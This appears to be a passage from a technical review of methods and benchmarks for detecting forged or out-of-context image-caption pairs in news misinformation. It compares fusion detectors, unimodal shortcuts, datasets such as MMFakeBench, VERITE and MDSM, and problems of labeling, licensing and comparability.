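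A much larger model can make more difference than any of these choices. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) reports that, when prompted without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 86.7% accuracy on MMFakeBench, GPT-5.5 reached 80.6% and GPT-4o reached 74.0%. Early fusion with XGBoost averaged 79.0% after training on the dataset. The comparison is rough, because this average includes detectors with weak encoders and the test pairs may differ. Still, Gemini's 7.7-point lead is far larger than the 1.2-point gap between early fusion and joined probabilities with XGBoost.

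### What removing the text or image measures

Sharma and Patil conclude that the detectors rely mainly on images, because removing the image lowered macro-precision by 13.42 points on average, while removing the text lowered it by 4.83. On VLDBench, removing the text lowered it by only 1.39 points. SHAP, a method that divides responsibility for a prediction among the inputs, supports this conclusion, attributing 62% of the predictions to image features on average.

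These figures measure how much the trained detectors relied on each input, not how much information each input contains. A detector may ignore a useful caption because the image already gives the answer. The team also removed inputs at test time without retraining, and a threshold that suits two scores may be badly wrong when only one remains.

In MiRAGeNews, when logistic regression combined the image and text probabilities, removing the image lowered macro-precision from 91.4% to 47.9%, but AUROC only from 96.5% to 87.3%. The text score still ranked most fakes above most genuine items, but the threshold no longer separated them.

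AUROC is therefore a better guide to what each input contains. When either the image score or the text score is missing, a linear combiner's ranking depends only on the other score. The table gives the AUROC for logistic regression with joined scores.

| Dataset | Both | Image score only | Text score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 84.9% | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| MiRAGeNews | 97.0% | 93.5% | 87.3% |
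| VLDBench | 70.2% | 68.3% | 64.5% |

On MMFakeBench, the text and the image are about equally informative. The image is more informative on the other two datasets, but by much less than the losses in macro-precision suggest. On VLDBench, the text might be more informative if the detector could read the whole article.

### Testing on another dataset

All of the detectors did much worse on datasets they had not trained on. Average macro-precision was 8 to 36 points lower than for detectors trained on the test dataset. The next table shows average AUROC.

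| Trained on | Tested on MMFakeBench | Tested on MiRAGeNews | Tested on VLDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 82.9% | 67.7% | 56.6% |
| MiRAGeNews | 69.3% | 94.6% | 48.9% |
| VLDBench | 54.7% | 53.1% | 68.4% |

Macro-precision fell least, by 8 points, when detectors trained on MMFakeBench were tested on VLDBench, but even detectors trained on VLDBench do poorly there, so the score had less room to fall. Transfer between MMFakeBench and MiRAGeNews was better, probably because both contain generated images.

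Some of the losses occur because the labels mean different things in different datasets. A detector trained on MiRAGeNews learns to recognize machine-made items, but on VLDBench it has to recognize likely disinformation. There is little reason for the first skill to help with the second task, and the AUROC of 48.9% suggests that it did not. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of shortcuts, because the sources, the kinds of fake and the meaning of the label all change at once.

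Early fusion kept a small lead in these tests, with a macro-precision of 56.16% against 55.45% for joined probabilities, but the choice hardly matters at this level. On MMFakeBench, detectors trained on the other two datasets were 55% and 49% accurate, below the 70% they would get from calling everything fake.

### Can a high score come from adding two separate clues?

Logistic regression was as good as XGBoost in average macro-precision (76.42% against 76.34%). In all three fusion methods, logistic regression can only add a contribution from the photo to one from the caption, so it cannot detect a mismatch when each looks normal on its own. Its strong results suggest that a detector can predict most of these labels without comparing the photo with the caption, an implication that Sharma and Patil do not discuss.

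XGBoost can compare the photo with the caption when it receives joined embeddings. Its gain from early fusion was largest on MMFakeBench, the only one of the three datasets with a class of mismatched pairs. There, macro-precision was 76.2% with joined embeddings and 73.5% with joined probabilities. The 2.7-point gain may come from comparing the photo with the caption, but a flexible classifier can also gain by making better use of each one separately.

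Hessel and Lee's check for comparisons between text and image, an additive projection, can separate these explanations. If *f*(*t*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) is the detector's score for text *i* with image *j*, and the test set has *N* pairs, the new score is

*f̂*(*t*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) = (1/*N*) Σₖ *f*(*t*ᵢ, *v*ₖ) + (1/*N*) Σₖ *f*(*t*ₖ, *v*ⱼ) − (1/*N*²) Σₖ Σₘ *f*(*t*ₖ, *v*ₘ)

The three terms are the text average, the image average and the overall average. One equation in the paper adds the overall average, but the algorithm correctly subtracts it. Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum of a text part and an image part has a smaller total squared difference from the original scores over all *N*² combinations.

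Suppose a detector gives the flood and library pairs the scores below, where a score above 0.5 means "fake". The number after each arrow is the score after projection.

| | Flood photo | Library photo |
|---|---|---|
| Flood caption | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.7 → 0.4 |
| Library caption | 0.9 → 0.6 | 0.3 → 0.6 |

The original detector gets all four pairs right. Its scores average 0.4 for the flood caption, 0.6 for the library caption, and 0.5 for each photo, and the overall average is also 0.5. After projection, the detector calls both pairs with the flood caption genuine and both pairs with the library caption fake, so it gets only two right. The projection keeps only the detector's slight tendency to score the library caption higher. The lost half of its accuracy came from comparing the captions with the photos.

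A detector that gave high scores to sensational captions, whatever the photo, would keep the same scores and accuracy after projection.

The projection lowered the neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8% on Hessel and Lee's artificial data. It made essentially no difference on six of their seven social media tasks, but lowered F1 by 2.4 points on the seventh, which was to classify how a tweet's text and image relate.

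A better score is weak evidence that a model compares text with image. On one of the sentiment tasks, a linear model was 76.1% accurate and a more flexible one 80.9%. The flexible model was still 80.7% accurate after projection, so nearly all of its gain came from better use of the text and image separately. XGBoost's 2.7-point gain on MMFakeBench could have the same source.

The projection describes one trained model on one set of data. If the projection makes no difference, the task may not require a comparison, but the model may also have had too few examples to learn one. Hessel and Lee also suggest that the encoders might miss details the model needs. In forgery detection, for example, if the encoder cannot identify the mayor, the classifier cannot compare the person in the image with the mayor's name.

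Sharma and Patil do not report a projection, although it would take little compute for their detectors. The method needs a score for every text with every image, or 4.84 million scores for their 2,200 MMFakeBench test pairs. With frozen encoders, only the small classifier has to run that many times. For models that need more compute, Hessel and Lee recommend random samples of about 500 pairs, which need 250,000 scores each.

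### Datasets that one modality can solve

A simpler check is to train separate detectors on the text alone and the image alone. If either does nearly as well as a detector that uses both, the dataset is a poor test of fusion. Papadopoulos and colleagues did this with a small transformer on frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings. Lin, Liu and colleagues later trained the same kind of detector on Fakeddit and MMFakeBench in *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025). The last column shows the accuracy of always predicting the more common label.

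| Test data | Text only | Image only | Both | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings, one subset | 50.0% | 53.7% | 84.3% | 50% |
| MMFakeBench | 75.5% | 80.8% | 83.8% | 69% |
| Fakeddit | 88.7% | 88.0% | 93.4% | 61% |
| Twitter, 2016 | 74.7% | 83.7% | 79.7% | 57% |
| COSMOS | 72.6% | 64.4% | 61.8% | 50% |

Only NewsCLIPpings clearly requires a detector to use both the text and the image. On MMFakeBench, using the text as well as the image raised the score by 3 points. On the Twitter dataset and COSMOS, the full detector did worse than a version that used only one of the two. The COSMOS detectors were trained on real news photos with misleading captions that people wrote for Reddit, and they may have learned to recognize that style of writing.

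Another problem with the Twitter results above is that the detectors' settings were chosen using the test set. Papadopoulos and colleagues inspected the code of earlier detectors, concluded that their developers had done this, and did the same so that the results would be comparable. With a separate validation set, both scores fell, but the image-only detector still scored higher (81.0%) than the full one (76.7%).

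Lin and colleagues also had three graduate students rate 300 pairs from Fakeddit and 300 from MMFakeBench to find out how many depend on one modality. For each pair, the students rated from 0 to 5 how far the image alone, the text alone, or only the two together would let them decide whether it was misinformation. The highest average rating determined the pair's category.

| | Image is enough | Text is enough | Both needed |
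|---|---|---|---|
| Fakeddit | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| MMFakeBench | 13% | 13% | 74% |

The students agreed well with each other, but their answers are hard to reconcile with the detectors' results. They judged that people need both the text and the image for three-quarters of Fakeddit, yet a text-only detector is 89% accurate. Detectors probably use clues that a person would not notice or count as evidence, such as the style of a particular Reddit forum. Fakeddit's labels come from the forum where each post appeared, so that clue would help a lot on Fakeddit but not elsewhere.

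People can also disagree about what makes a pair one-sided. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined 300 Fakeddit posts. By their own rough estimate, the text or the image carried the misinformation almost by itself in 45% of them, and only 14% were misinformation that depended on both. Most of the rest were jokes and other harmless posts. The students' 75% therefore does not mean that three-quarters of Fakeddit is a good test of a detector's ability to compare text with images.

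After Lin and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on MMFakeBench, a language model that received only the text and a multimodal model that received only the image were each 100% accurate on 400 validation pairs. The team treats these strange results as a sign that the models had reached the limit of what the dataset can measure.

Shortcuts alone can hardly explain a perfect score. Some mismatched pairs and some real pairs in MMFakeBench have genuine news captions, so the wording should not reliably separate them. Overlap between the training and validation pairs, or an error in the evaluation, seems more likely. The smaller detectors' results in the table are better evidence that MMFakeBench contains strong single-modality clues.

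Lin and colleagues mainly wanted to identify one-sided pairs automatically, and they tried three methods. One compares a detector's predictions with and without each modality, one measures how much of a multimodal model's attention goes to the text and to the image, and one estimates the causal effect of each part of the pair. The majority vote of the three methods matched the students' category for 79.3% of Fakeddit pairs and 83.3% of MMFakeBench pairs.

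Answering "both needed" every time would score about 75% and 74%, so these figures are less impressive than they look. None of the three methods beat that baseline on its own. Replacing one of the underlying detectors lowered the majority vote on MMFakeBench from 83.3% to 60.0%. The method is not yet reliable enough to clean a dataset.

### VERITE and the effect of balance

Papadopoulos and colleagues designed VERITE to make clues from the text or image alone less useful. They took false claims about photos from Snopes and Reuters and left out cases where the photo was only decoration. For each remaining photo, they collected the false caption and wrote a true one from the fact-check. They used Google to find a similar but wrong photo for the true caption. In one case, they replaced a photo of a collapsed railway bridge in Russia with a photo of one in Chile.

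The resulting dataset has 338 true pairs, 338 miscaptioned pairs and 324 out-of-context pairs. For balance, it uses the original photos and nearly all the true captions twice. The team also removed words such as "supposedly" and "allegedly", which could give away a false claim, and rewrote the false captions to match the structure of the true ones more closely.

Rewriting claims can introduce clues of its own, so dataset builders should test for them. *VeriTaS* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, compared accuracy on original claims with accuracy on claims its builders had rewritten, and found no strong evidence of a systematic stylistic shortcut.

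On VERITE's three classes, the best detector reached 52.1%, compared with at most 43.7% for text alone and 37.5% for images alone. Using both text and image finally helped consistently, but the score was still low. The best detector recognized 70.7% of the true pairs, 52.2% of the out-of-context pairs and only 33.4% of the miscaptioned ones.

The balance between labels can affect which detector scores higher. When Papadopoulos and colleagues left out the out-of-context pairs and asked detectors to separate true pairs from miscaptioned ones, every photo still appeared under both labels, but each caption appeared under only one. A text-only detector then reached 64.8% accuracy, compared with 58.4% for the full detector trained on the same data. The team therefore advises against using this two-class version as a benchmark.

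The same experiments include a small controlled test of fusion, in which the better method depended on the benchmark. One detector joined the CLIP embeddings end to end, and the other passed them through attention layers. Averaged over eight sets of training data, attention scored 49.5% on VERITE and joining scored 47.1%. On COSMOS, with the training data that worked best there, attention scored 61.8%, joining scored 66.9%, and the text alone scored 72.6%.

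The training data mattered too. With attention, scores on VERITE ranged from 47.7% when training on captions with swapped names to 52.1% after adding misleading captions written by people.

Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection*, went further and had a multimodal language model write the false captions. The model was given each photo with its true caption and changed the caption's meaning. For example, it described people in a flood as "enjoying a leisurely swim in the flooded streets". The team chose the model's instructions by checking how easily the same model could detect the results. Instructions that produced obvious fakes or left the caption true were of little use.

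Their detector, LAMAR, also has a network that tries to reconstruct the embedding of the true caption from the photo and the caption it receives, so the classifier can use the reconstruction in place of the missing true caption. When trained on the new captions, LAMAR did 7.8% better on VERITE than when trained on swapped names, and 10.4% better than when trained on photos matched with misleading captions from elsewhere. These gains came from the training data, since the detector stayed the same.

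## What happens when the forger makes text and image agree?

If a forger puts the rival's face on the mayor's body but leaves the caption alone, the pair contradicts itself, because the caption names the mayor and the photo shows the rival. DGM4 has many pairs like this. If the forger also changes the name in the caption to match, the contradiction disappears. A multimodal language model makes this easy because it can write a caption to fit the edited photo.

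Such a forgery defeats any detector that relies only on how well text and image match. If *s* is the match score, from CLIP or any other model, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a pair is fake:

P(fake | *s*) / P(genuine | *s*) = [P(*s* | fake) / P(*s* | genuine)] · [P(fake) / P(genuine)]

When forged captions fit their photos exactly as well as genuine captions do, the first ratio on the right is 1 for every score. The score then leaves the odds unchanged, and its AUROC is 50%. A caption that a forger writes from the picture may even match it better than genuine captions usually do. A detector could learn to treat a very high score as a sign of forgery, but only from examples of such forgeries.

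### Two datasets of matching forgeries

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coherence Trap*, introduced MDSM, a dataset of 441,423 pairs from the Guardian, the New York Times, the Washington Post, USA Today and the BBC. It has five kinds of fake:

| Photo | Caption |
|---|---|
| Swapped face | Original, with the new person's name |
| Swapped face | Written by a language model |
| Edited expression or age | Original |
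| Edited expression or age | Written by a language model |
| Original | Written by a language model |

The language model, Qwen2-VL, wrote each false caption to suit the photo and the people in it. But not every fake in MDSM is an aligned forgery. As in DGM4, an edited expression can clash with an original caption that mentions the person's mood. The photo in the last row is genuine, so its pixels contain no trace of forgery.

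*Beyond Artificial Misalignment* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar dataset, SAMM, in which every fake has both an edited photo and an edited caption. About 80,000 of its 260,970 pairs have a swapped face and a matching new name in the caption. Another 69,000 have an edited expression and words describing the new emotion added to the caption. The other 111,000 are genuine, so a detector that labels every pair fake would be right about 57% of the time.

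The captions in SAMM match the faces but are often implausible. The new faces and names came at random from a collection of celebrities, so one fake shows a Gulf prince in a police truck outside a court in Port-au-Prince. Some of the added emotional phrases are also awkward, such as one describing the Greek politician Yanis Varoufakis as "under a cloud due to his current sadness". Detectors may therefore score well on SAMM by learning to spot unlikely people and awkward wording, which a careful forger would avoid.

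### How detectors did on MDSM

Zhang and colleagues compared their detector, AMD, with HAMMER, ViLT and FKA-Owl, a 2024 detector built on a multimodal language model with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the results after training on New York Times pairs. "Face box" is again the average box overlap, here over all five outlets.

| | New York Times | Mean of the other four outlets | Mean of all five | Face box |
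|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 83.27% | 70.64% | 73.17% | 20.27% |
| HAMMER | 79.20% | 68.91% | 70.96% | 23.34% |
| FKA-Owl | 94.67% | 78.84% | 81.60% | 46.23% |
| AMD | 92.24% | 81.89% | 83.96% | 63.56% |

(FKA-Owl's five scores actually average 82.00%, so the paper's 81.60% seems to be a small error.)

FKA-Owl was the most accurate on the outlet it had trained on, but AMD was more accurate on each of the other four. AMD had a larger lead after training on the Guardian, averaging 88.18% against 84.12%.

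These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing the share of fakes. The scores of general-purpose models give a rough idea of that share. Without any training on the task, GPT-4o averaged 33.92% and Gemini 2.0 averaged 38.83%. Random guessing would score about 50% whatever the share of fakes, so these models mostly chose the less common label. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

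A detector's accuracy cannot fall below the share of the less common label unless its verdicts are worse than random. GPT-4o scored 23.62% on the Washington Post pairs, so the more common label probably makes up at least 76% of them. That label is almost certainly "fake", because there are five kinds of fake pair and only one kind of genuine pair. A program that labeled every pair fake would therefore beat ViLT (65.71%), HAMMER (68.50%) and FKA-Owl (75.49%) on these pairs, though not AMD (82.64%). Its average score over the five outlets would be at least 66%. These estimates would be too high if the test counted badly formatted answers as errors, because GPT-4o's score would then understate its accuracy.

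The share of fakes also seems to vary by outlet. GPT-4o scored 48.48% on the New York Times, which suggests a more even mix of genuine and fake pairs. A detector trained on that mix may call too many Washington Post pairs genuine even if it ranks them well. AUROC would distinguish this error from poor ranking, but the comparison uses accuracy.

### Why did HAMMER fall behind ViLT?

HAMMER was 8 points more accurate than ViLT in the original DGM4 tests. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained both on DGM4's Guardian pairs, where HAMMER averaged 65.45% and ViLT averaged 55.24%. On MDSM, however, HAMMER was 2 points behind ViLT. Zhang and colleagues argue that HAMMER's contrastive training teaches it to detect conflicts between text and image, which no longer helps when the two agree.

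The argument is plausible. HAMMER's contrastive loss pushes the embeddings of an edited photo and its caption apart, even when the caption describes the edited photo correctly. This could hurt detection as well as fail to help it. But removing the contrastive loss lowered HAMMER's accuracy on DGM4 by only 0.4 points, so the missing benefit cannot explain why a 10-point lead became a deficit.

SAMM provides stronger evidence against the explanation. Its captions also match the edited faces, yet HAMMER was 92.43% accurate on it, compared with 88.83% for ViLT. The change of news outlet does not explain the MDSM result either, because HAMMER was already 4 points behind ViLT on the New York Times, the outlet both detectors were trained on.

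SAMM and MDSM also differ in how much of the caption is false. SAMM keeps most of each original caption and labels the changed words, so HAMMER can learn to find them. MDSM has no such labels, so HAMMER presumably trained on it without one of its five losses. HAMMER still located edited faces in New York Times photos much better than ViLT, with an average overlap of 51.34% against 22.73%. A cleaner experiment would train both detectors on the same edited photos twice, once with matching captions and once with mismatched ones.

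### AMD's two passes

AMD starts from Florence-2, a small multimodal model that can describe images and locate objects in them. It adds "artifact tokens", a short list of learned embeddings meant to collect signs of forgery. A pair goes through the detector as follows:

1. The photo becomes a list of embeddings *V*. The caption, together with a multiple-choice question about possible edits, becomes another list *T*. The detector places the artifact tokens *A* between them, giving the sequence [*V*; *A*; *T*].
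2. A frozen copy of Florence-2's encoder processes the sequence. Its attention layers let the artifact tokens draw on the photo and the text, which produces [*V*′; *A*′; *T*′].
3. The detector keeps *A*′ but goes back to the original photo and text embeddings, giving [*V*; *A*′; *T*].
4. A trainable encoder and decoder process this sequence and write the answer as text. The answer says which kinds of edit are present and gives the coordinates of any edited face.

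During training, a small classifier predicts from *A*′ alone whether the pair is fake. The encoder in the first pass is frozen, so the classifier's loss updates only the artifact tokens and the classifier itself. Restoring *V* and *T* in the third step is meant to preserve the general knowledge in Florence-2's representations.

Another loss keeps the artifact tokens from all learning the same thing. If *a*ᵢ is the embedding of token *i*, part of this loss is

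Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*a*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ)²

which is zero when all the tokens are at right angles to each other. The other part discourages a token from putting most of its magnitude into a few positions.

Zhang and colleagues added the components one at a time to measure what each contributes. The figures are averages over the five outlets for a detector trained on the New York Times. "Kinds of edit" is mean average precision, which measures how well the detector ranks pairs by how likely they are to contain each kind of edit.

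| | Accuracy | Kinds of edit | Face box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence-2, fine-tuned | 76.92% | 46.38% | 58.77% |
| With the first pass | 82.93% | 47.12% | 60.13% |
| With a loss for locating faces | 82.97% | 47.18% | 61.78% |
| With real-or-fake losses for image and text features | 83.42% | 66.47% | 62.14% |
| With the loss that keeps tokens different | 83.96% | 69.39% | 63.56% |

The first pass accounts for 6 of the 7 points gained in accuracy. The real-or-fake losses hardly changed accuracy but made the model much better at identifying edits. However, fine-tuned Florence-2 was already 6 points more accurate than HAMMER without any of these additions, so the choice of pretrained model mattered about as much as the artifact tokens.

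AMD is also much smaller than FKA-Owl, with 277 million parameters. On the same graphics card, AMD checked about 13 pairs per second, FKA-Owl about 1.3, and HAMMER 61.

### Looking people up

RamDG, the detector built for SAMM, looks up each name from the caption in a database of celebrities, which holds three photos of each person along with their gender, birth year, occupation and main achievements. It adds the written facts to the caption and uses cross-attention to combine the celebrity photos with the news photo.

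| | Accuracy | Face box | F1 for altered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 88.83% | 65.38% | 73.40% |
| HAMMER | 92.43% | 77.68% | 84.31% |
| FKA-Owl | 92.60% | 66.40% | 27.66% |
| RamDG without the database | 91.00% | 75.77% | 83.49% |
| RamDG | 94.66% | 80.90% | 84.83% |

Without the database, RamDG was less accurate than HAMMER, so its lead depends on the added information. Most of the benefit came from the written facts. RamDG scored 93.73% with only those facts and 91.17% with only the photos. Removing occupation from the full set lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than removing any other fact.

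That would be expected if RamDG benefits from SAMM's random choice of celebrities. Knowing that someone is a prince makes a caption about a police truck in Haiti look wrong. Such knowledge would not help against a forger who replaced the mayor with the rival, since both are local politicians. The database also supplied the faces for the swaps, so it always includes the inserted person. A detector working on real posts would often find no entry for that person.

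Another result makes it less clear how much looking people up helps. Shen and colleagues switched the database off and tested RamDG on people absent from its training data. It was still 94.1% accurate, compared with 92.0% for HAMMER. Training with the facts may have improved RamDG even when it can't use them later, or this part of the test may be easier.

### Scores on a mixed test

*The Coherence Trap* and *Beyond Artificial Misalignment* share an author, Yaxiong Wang, who also worked on a later detector, OmniVL-Guard, and its successor, OmniVL-Guard Pro. The results in these four papers are therefore not independent checks on one another.

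*OmniVL-Guard* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to detect forged text, images, videos and text-image pairs. The model was Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on 73,000 examples, each with written reasoning and a correct answer. Stronger models wrote the first examples, and successive versions of the detector produced more. For the hardest cases, one model wrote the reasoning after seeing the answer, and another rewrote that reasoning as if the answer were unknown.

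The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, on another 110,000 items. For the tasks that require locating a forgery, the reward rises steeply with accuracy. If *m* is the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes, from 0 to 1, the reward is

(exp(3*m*) − 1) / (exp(3) − 1).

An overlap of 0.5 earns 0.18 and an overlap of 0.9 earns 0.73. Without such a reward, the easier real-or-fake task dominated the training.

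The test for text-image pairs pools SAMM, MDSM, DGM4 and NewsCLIPpings, so it mixes forgeries that agree with forgeries that do not.

| | Accuracy on the pooled pairs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, without training on the task | 58.42% |
| AMD | 65.34% |
| HAMMER | 71.23% |
| FKA-Owl | 72.08% |
| OmniVL-Guard | 75.52% |

On NewsCLIPpings, AMD, the best detector on MDSM, scored 6 points below HAMMER. One possible reason is that the fakes in NewsCLIPpings have no editing traces for AMD's artifact tokens to capture, so the mismatch between text and image is the only clue. A detector that does well on forgeries whose text and image agree may do poorly on the simplest kind of out-of-context pair.

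In the same paper, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were 73.71% and 74.54% accurate without training on the task. These figures appear to be averages over text, images, videos and pairs, a measure on which OmniVL-Guard scored 90.85%. The two models may have scored much lower on pairs alone, as Qwen3-VL-235B did, with 58.42% on pairs against an average of 70.9%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

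OmniVL-Guard was 79.38% accurate on MMFakeBench, which the paper treats as unfamiliar data. HAMMER, FKA-Owl and AMD scored between 59% and 62%, less than the 70% they would have got by calling every pair fake. But MMFakeBench reuses pairs from NewsCLIPpings and DGM4, which were part of the training data, so the test may be more familiar than it seems.

### What evidence is left?

Matching the caption to the photo does not remove traces of editing from the photo. HAMMER detected DGM4's image forgeries almost as well from the photo alone, so a better caption should not make much difference there. AMD's results also suggest that edited faces are easier to detect than false captions. On the New York Times, its average precision was 88.45% for edited expressions and 79.84% for fabricated text. On other outlets, it was 71.37% and 57.53%. The real gap may be larger, because it is easier to score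 well on a more common class, and fabricated text occurs in three of MDSM's five kinds of fake while edited expressions occur in only two.

However, the face-editing programs used to make MDSM and SAMM date from 2023 or earlier, and current image generators may leave fewer or different traces. The captions may also contain traces of the language model, but a short caption gives a detector little evidence, and a forger can avoid these traces by writing the caption by hand.

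Outside knowledge can expose a forgery even when the text and image look consistent. Anyone who knows that the rival was abroad on Tuesday can reject the picture of the visit to Mill Street. Zeng and colleagues mention a fact-checker who used Nigeria's driving rules to help expose a generated picture of Muslims praying on a road in Abuja. Their detector, MIC, automates this kind of check on pictures that fit a claim except for one edited detail. It outputs a verdict, the kind of detail at fault (one of nine, such as flags, clothing or road signs), and an explanation of why that detail conflicts with the claim.

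MIC is a 4-billion-parameter model that first learned to imitate reference answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts and explanations close to the reference, and this second stage raised macro-F1 by more than 4 points. MIC scored about 90 on edits that added things it had not seen in training, and about 95 on the other test. On that other test, the best model without this training, Qwen3-VL-30B, scored 63.96, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 53.89.

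MIC uses the claim as well as the image, since its scores fell when the team removed the claim. Its scores also fell on pictures from an unfamiliar generator, FLUX.2, so it had probably learned some traces of the original generator. In a sample of 30 errors, it missed a cultural detail in 11 cases and connected a detail with the wrong country or brand in nine. The larger limitation for aligned forgeries is that every fake in this test contains a deliberately added contradiction, and this check has nothing to find if a forger gets the flags and road signs right.

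A model's knowledge also goes out of date. *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave its detector web search and tools for examining parts of an image. Accuracy on the pooled text-image pairs rose to 78.91%, although the training changed as well as the tools. On 12,416 written claims, half of them true, about events from January 2025 to March 2026, the detector was 86.5% accurate with search and 62.3% without.

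That 24-point difference overstates the value of search for ordinary claims, because the team kept only claims that Qwen3-VL-235B could not judge from memory but could judge when given evidence. The claims also had no pictures, so the result shows that search helps to check a caption, but not whether it helps to expose a forged photo.

A checker can sometimes find the original of an edited photo by searching for it, as Lead Stories did with the picture of Trump and Kennedy. A wholly generated scene has no original, so the checker has to look for reports of the event itself. Finding none is good evidence against the event only if someone would have reported it. The mayor's visit to Mill Street, for example, might have gone unreported even if it took place.

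## Why has no dataset become the shared standard?

Researchers have built many datasets of forged text-image pairs, and a few are common references. Most early-fusion detectors for edited news pairs have published DGM4 scores, and work on out-of-context pairs often uses the same subset of NewsCLIPpings. But the field lacks one agreed task, test set and protocol covering synthetic text, synthetic images and the relation between them.

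Research on images alone is closer to a shared standard than research on forged text-image pairs, which are harder to standardize. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) credits DeepfakeBench with giving face-forgery detectors a common way to prepare data and run tests, and GenImage with supplying millions of images from eight generators.

### Labels that disagree

*FVH-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful generated images, lists both NewsCLIPpings and MMFakeBench as misinformation benchmarks. But every fake in NewsCLIPpings is a mismatched pair, while MMFakeBench also includes false texts and false images. The paper adds that a synthetic image is not necessarily harmful.

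Evaluations of images alone disagree too. Suppose someone uses ordinary photo-editing software, without AI, to put the rival's face on the mayor's body. In AI FORCE, a public competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, detectors had to separate fully synthetic images from authentic ones. "Authentic" included photos edited without AI (DARPA, *SemaFor* page), so this photo would count as authentic. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) labels a picture fake if it is AI-generated or manipulated. It labels face swaps made after 2023 fake, because most recent swaps use AI, and all others "unknown". A 2025 image test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assumed wholly generated pictures, according to its specification, so it doesn't cover the edited photo.

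The same picture can therefore be authentic, fake or out of scope, depending on the definition. If such edits made up a fifth of a test set, a detector that was perfect by AI FORCE's definition would be 80% accurate by Deepfake-Eval-2024's.

### Photos and posts that are hard to share

The copyright in a news photo usually belongs to a photographer, an agency or a news outlet, so a dataset builder cannot freely republish it. Social media posts are restricted too. Biamby and colleagues collected 884,331 tweets with images, but Twitter's terms allowed them to release only the tweet IDs. Other researchers have to download the posts again, and some will have disappeared, so two teams can report scores on nominally the same dataset after testing on different posts.

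Images of faces also raise the question of consent. Most of the media in Deepfake-Eval-2024 came from people who used TrueMedia's detection service, under terms that allowed anything they uploaded to be shared. Those terms bind the uploader, who is often neither the photographer nor the person in the picture.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems in *TextRich* when they made fake receipts, posters and other pictures full of text. They extracted general properties, such as layout and style, from real documents and used them to write prompts without copying any names. This works for a receipt, but a forged news pair usually has to show or name a real person.

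### Text of unknown origin

People rarely reveal whether a language model wrote their posts. Chandra and colleagues could trace many pictures to a source with a reverse image search, then look for signs of generation such as impossible anatomy. Searching for a caption may show where it first appeared, but not who or what wrote it. Yang and colleagues labeled each social media post as a whole, so their labels don't identify the origin of its text.

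A builder could instead label the text with an existing detector. Chandra and colleagues did something similar for audio clips they could not trace, marking a clip fake only if they heard implausible traits in it and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake. They acknowledge that their audio labels therefore correlate with existing detectors. The problem would be worse for captions, because text detectors miss most machine-written texts that short, and the benchmark would give higher scores to detectors that agree with a poor one.

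Dates can help establish that images and captions are not AI-generated. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assumed in *Could AI Trace and Explain the Origins of AI-Generated Images and Text?* that photos from ImageNet were genuine because the collection dates from 2015. Captions published before chatbots became common are equally safe to treat as human-written. However, if all the human captions are old and the machine-written ones describe recent events, a detector can learn to tell them apart by the events they describe.

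Most builders therefore generate the synthetic text themselves. They know exactly where it came from, but they learn nothing about how forgers write.

### Generators that date quickly

Chandra and colleagues collected media that people flagged in 2024 as possibly manipulated. The AUROC of open-source image detectors was 45% lower on this collection than on the datasets their developers had used, and no open-source detector for any kind of media exceeded 58%. Newer generators explain only part of this drop. Many users uploaded items because they could not judge them by eye, so both real and fake items were probably harder than usual.

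In *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 20,000 screenshots, documents and other pictures containing text, half of them generated. The average accuracy of a representative group of detectors fell from 86.7% on GenImage to 51.8% on these pictures. To separate the effect of the content from that of the generator, the team compared text-heavy fakes with fakes of ordinary scenes, all made by one recent generator, GPT Image-2. Most detectors caught 10% to 35% of the text-heavy fakes and 40% to 95% of the ordinary scenes.

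Much of the fall in detection performance comes from the text in the pictures, and some detectors still work on a new generator's images of ordinary scenes. But older generators could not make convincing screenshots, so a benchmark has to add new kinds of forgery as well as new generators.

### Separate communities

In *DetectZoo*, Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) describe detectors for text, images and audio as belonging to "entirely separate ecosystems". Each of the eleven earlier toolkits and benchmarks they compared covered only one of the three. This separation has technical reasons. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that text detectors rely on word probabilities and image detectors on patterns of fine detail, and finds no unified framework across modalities.

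The word "multimodal" can obscure this separation. Fang and colleagues call their 287,000-item collection multimodal, but its machine-written texts, which include reviews of scientific papers, are unrelated to its images, so it contains no pairs for a detector to compare.

The communities also measure performance differently. In *Toward Generalized Detection of Synthetic Media*, Hussain, Rahman and Bhattacharjee (2025) reviewed 24 papers, mostly on video and audio, which variously used accuracy, AUROC, F1, average precision or equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common). Ebrahimi and colleagues say that differences in data splits, thresholds and image preparation also make results impossible to compare across papers.

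Two results from 2026 show how large the effect can be. TextRich and TextFake both tested NPR, which looks for relationships between neighboring pixels, and Ojha and colleagues' 2023 CLIP-based detector.

| | TextRich, accuracy | TextRich, fakes caught | TextFake, accuracy | TextFake, fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 89.0% | 81.2% | 62.1% | 24.7% |
| Classifier on CLIP | 50.3% | 7.9% | 61.9% | 52.0% |

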